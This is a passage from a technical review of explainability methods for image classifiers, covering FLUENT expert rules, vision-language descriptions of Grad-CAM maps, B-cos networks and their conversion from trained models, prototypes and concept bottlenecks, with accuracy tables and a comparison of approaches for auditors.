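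FLUENT also illustrates the concepts in its rule. For a concept the rule requires, it highlights the patch whose removal most lowers the concept predictor's score. An ordinary heatmap cannot show that a concept, such as a fuzzy body, is missing. For a concept that must be absent, FLUENT finds a similar photograph that contains it and highlights it there.

Mirhaji and colleagues tested 12 backbones on synthetic images, with three classes and six rules, and on photographs of three groups of bees, with one rule each. The table gives accuracies in per cent for four of the backbones.

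| Backbone | Synthetic: classifier | Synthetic: correct rule | Synthetic: class of the selected rule | Bees: classifier | Bees: correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.0 | 69.7 | 85.3 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2-Large | 99.3 | 93.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 85.8 |
| ViT-Base (DINO) | 99.7 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 97.7 | 84.3 |
| Swin-Base | 99.0 | 94.7 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 98.2 |

On the bees, rule accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 98.2% across the 12 backbones and was always lower than the classifier's own accuracy. These figures may be too high, because the researchers estimated the error rates on data that included every test image. Nobody checked which concepts were visible in each photograph, so a rule counted as correct if it belonged to the right kind of bee. The confidence scores can also be misleading. ConvNeXt's averaged 0.967, although 14% of its rules were wrong.

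Mirhaji and colleagues state that FLUENT's rule doesn't reconstruct the classifier's reasoning, and the ResNet-50 result on synthetic images shows this most clearly. The selected rule pointed to the right class far more often than the classifier did, so for at least 46% of the images the rule supported a different label from the classifier's. A classifier that recognises bees by the flowers behind them could still be paired with a correct rule about green heads. FLUENT is therefore better suited to teaching someone to identify bees than to auditing the classifier.

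### Letting another model describe the heatmap

A vision-language model can also describe in words what a heatmap highlights. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) black out the parts of an image that fall outside the bright region of its Grad-CAM map. They give the masked image and the predicted label to a vision-language model, which describes what is visible and scores from 0 to 5 how well it supports the label. They then sort the images into four groups by score and by whether the prediction was correct. One group contains correct predictions for which the classifier apparently relied on the wrong part of the image.

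On 200 images, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.54 with the researchers' own, while the researchers' scores correlated with one another at 0.71 on average. The researchers accepted 86% of the model's descriptions, compared with 76% when they gave it an ordinary heatmap overlay. They also trained 31 classifiers of cats and dogs, some on data where every cat picture had a red dot in the corner. A classifier's share of images with a wrong prediction or a low score correlated at 0.70 with whether it had trained on the dots.

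A red dot far from the animal is easy to describe because the masked picture shows it on its own. A masked picture of the dog's head would show fur, ears and collar together, and the describing model couldn't tell which one mattered because it has no access to the classifier's computation. Any error in the Grad-CAM map also carries over into the description. Newer vision-language models would probably write better descriptions, but they would have the same limitations. The method is useful for sorting thousands of heatmaps so that a person can look at the suspicious ones.

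### B-cos transformers

*B-cos Networks* (2022) proposes training the network to be explainable instead of improving the explanation method. It replaces each linear unit, which outputs $w^\top x$, with

$$f(x) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w^\top x,$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. With $B = 1$, this is an ordinary linear unit with scaled weights. With $B = 2$, an input of length 10 that points exactly along $w$ gives 10, but one at a cosine of 0.5 gives 2.5 instead of 5. A unit can respond strongly only if its weights resemble the input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task.

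For a given image, the cosine factor is a fixed number, so all the layers, including attention, combine into a single matrix $W(x)$, as in DAVE. Here the output is exactly $W(x)\,x$ because the network has no bias terms. As *B-cos GNNs* (2026) explains, a ReLU network can be rewritten in a similar way, but its weights don't generally resemble the relevant patterns. B-cos networks receive each colour and its complement as separate channels, so the rows of $W(x)$ can be drawn as colour pictures of what the model responded to. These pictures give more detail than a heatmap, and for the dog they might show the outline of an ear or a red band at the neck.

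The earlier objection to holding attention constant also applies here. If $x = (3, 4)$, $w = (1, 0)$ and $B = 2$, the cosine is 0.6, the output is 1.8, and the explanation assigns 1.8 to the first input and nothing to the second. But removing the second input would raise the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The explanation adds up exactly to the output but doesn't show this effect. Wróbel and colleagues also showed with DAVE that the built-in maps aren't the best available for these networks.

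### Converting a finished model

Training a large model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts existing models. The method first rewrites the model as a B-cos network with $B = 1$, which doesn't change its outputs. It then sets $B$ to 2, removes the biases and fine-tunes the model to recover its accuracy. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

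| Model | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| ViT-Small | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| ViT-Base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| ViT-Large | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| ViT-Large with initial convolutions | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-50, improved training | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |

Conversion lowers the transformers' accuracy by at most one point, though these are fairly weak versions. The ResNet-50 with the best original training lost 3.6 points, which suggests that highly tuned models lose more. Conversion also saves less training on larger models. ViT-Small matched the accuracy of its from-scratch version after 10 passes through the data instead of 90, but ViT-Large needed 66, and the large model with initial convolutions never matched its from-scratch version.

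The converted transformers localised far better than the original models did with the same kind of map, tested on the grid of four photographs also used in the DAVE experiments. The original models' maps are a weak baseline, however, and Arya and colleagues compared their own maps with Grad-CAM and other standard methods only on two convolutional networks. It is therefore less certain that their maps would outperform a good post-hoc method on a transformer.

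They also converted a version of CLIP, but one with a ResNet-50 as its image encoder. The converted model kept much of CLIP's ability to classify without task-specific training. Explanations of its actual similarity score were rather diffuse. The sharpest maps came from giving more weight to image regions that already matched the text, but these maps explain a modified score instead of the one CLIP uses.

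*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies the idea to models that generate images from text. The method can link parts of a generated image to words in the prompt and detect concepts the model left out, but image quality was lower. None of these experiments shows how conversion would affect a backbone like DINOv3, whose abilities come from training on far more data than ImageNet contains.

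### Prototypes and concept layers

Other designs change how the model reaches its decision. ProtoPNet (2019) learns typical image patches for each class, called prototypes, and classifies a new image by how closely its parts resemble them. Its explanations take the form "this beak looks like that beak". Mirhaji and colleagues describe later versions that share prototypes between classes, count evidence against a class, or use transformer backbones. *DINO-QPM* (2026) aims to adapt visual foundation models so that people can understand their classification as a whole.

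A model can treat two patches as similar for reasons that people don't see, such as texture or lighting, so a prototype has the same ambiguity as the highlighted dog's head. Transformers add a further problem, because a token that matches a prototype may contain information from elsewhere in the image.

Concept bottleneck models deal with the ambiguity by first predicting named concepts, then predicting the label from those concepts alone. A user can correct a wrong concept and see the label change. They usually need training images with concept labels, and a predictor called "ear" may still respond to something else that appears alongside ears.

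### Choosing between the routes

| Approach | What it needs | Main cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of a finished model | Usually access to gradients or activations | From one run to thousands per image | Where the evidence is |
| Describing CLIP's heads in text | A CLIP model and a pool of sentences | Little computation, some manual labelling | The themes of some heads, and where they apply |
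| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from many images | Training once per layer, then naming features | Features nobody thought of in advance, with an off switch |
| Expert rules (FLUENT) | Concept labels and rules from experts | Expert time | Which rule fits the image, including absent features |
| B-cos conversion | The model's weights and training data | Fine-tuning, sometimes accuracy | Where the evidence is, with colour and shape |
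| Prototypes or a concept layer | A new final part, often retraining | Training, sometimes concept labels | Which examples or concepts the decision passed through |

An auditor can use the last two approaches only on a model that its owner is willing to replace. A converted or retrained model is also a different model, so its explanations can't establish why the original made a past decision. A hospital choosing its next system could reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy for a B-cos model, but someone investigating the system already in use needs a post-hoc method.

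For an existing backbone, sparse autoencoders do the most to fill the gap that heatmaps leave, because they can suggest a cue that nobody suspected. Heatmaps remain useful for checking what activates a feature, as Han and colleagues did. In the dog example, an auditor might find a feature that seems to respond to collars, and then find that suppressing it lowers the score for "dog". The feature could still represent something other than collars. Editing the collar out of the photograph and rerunning the unmodified model would test whether the collar affects the score, without relying on the autoencoder or on the name given to the feature.
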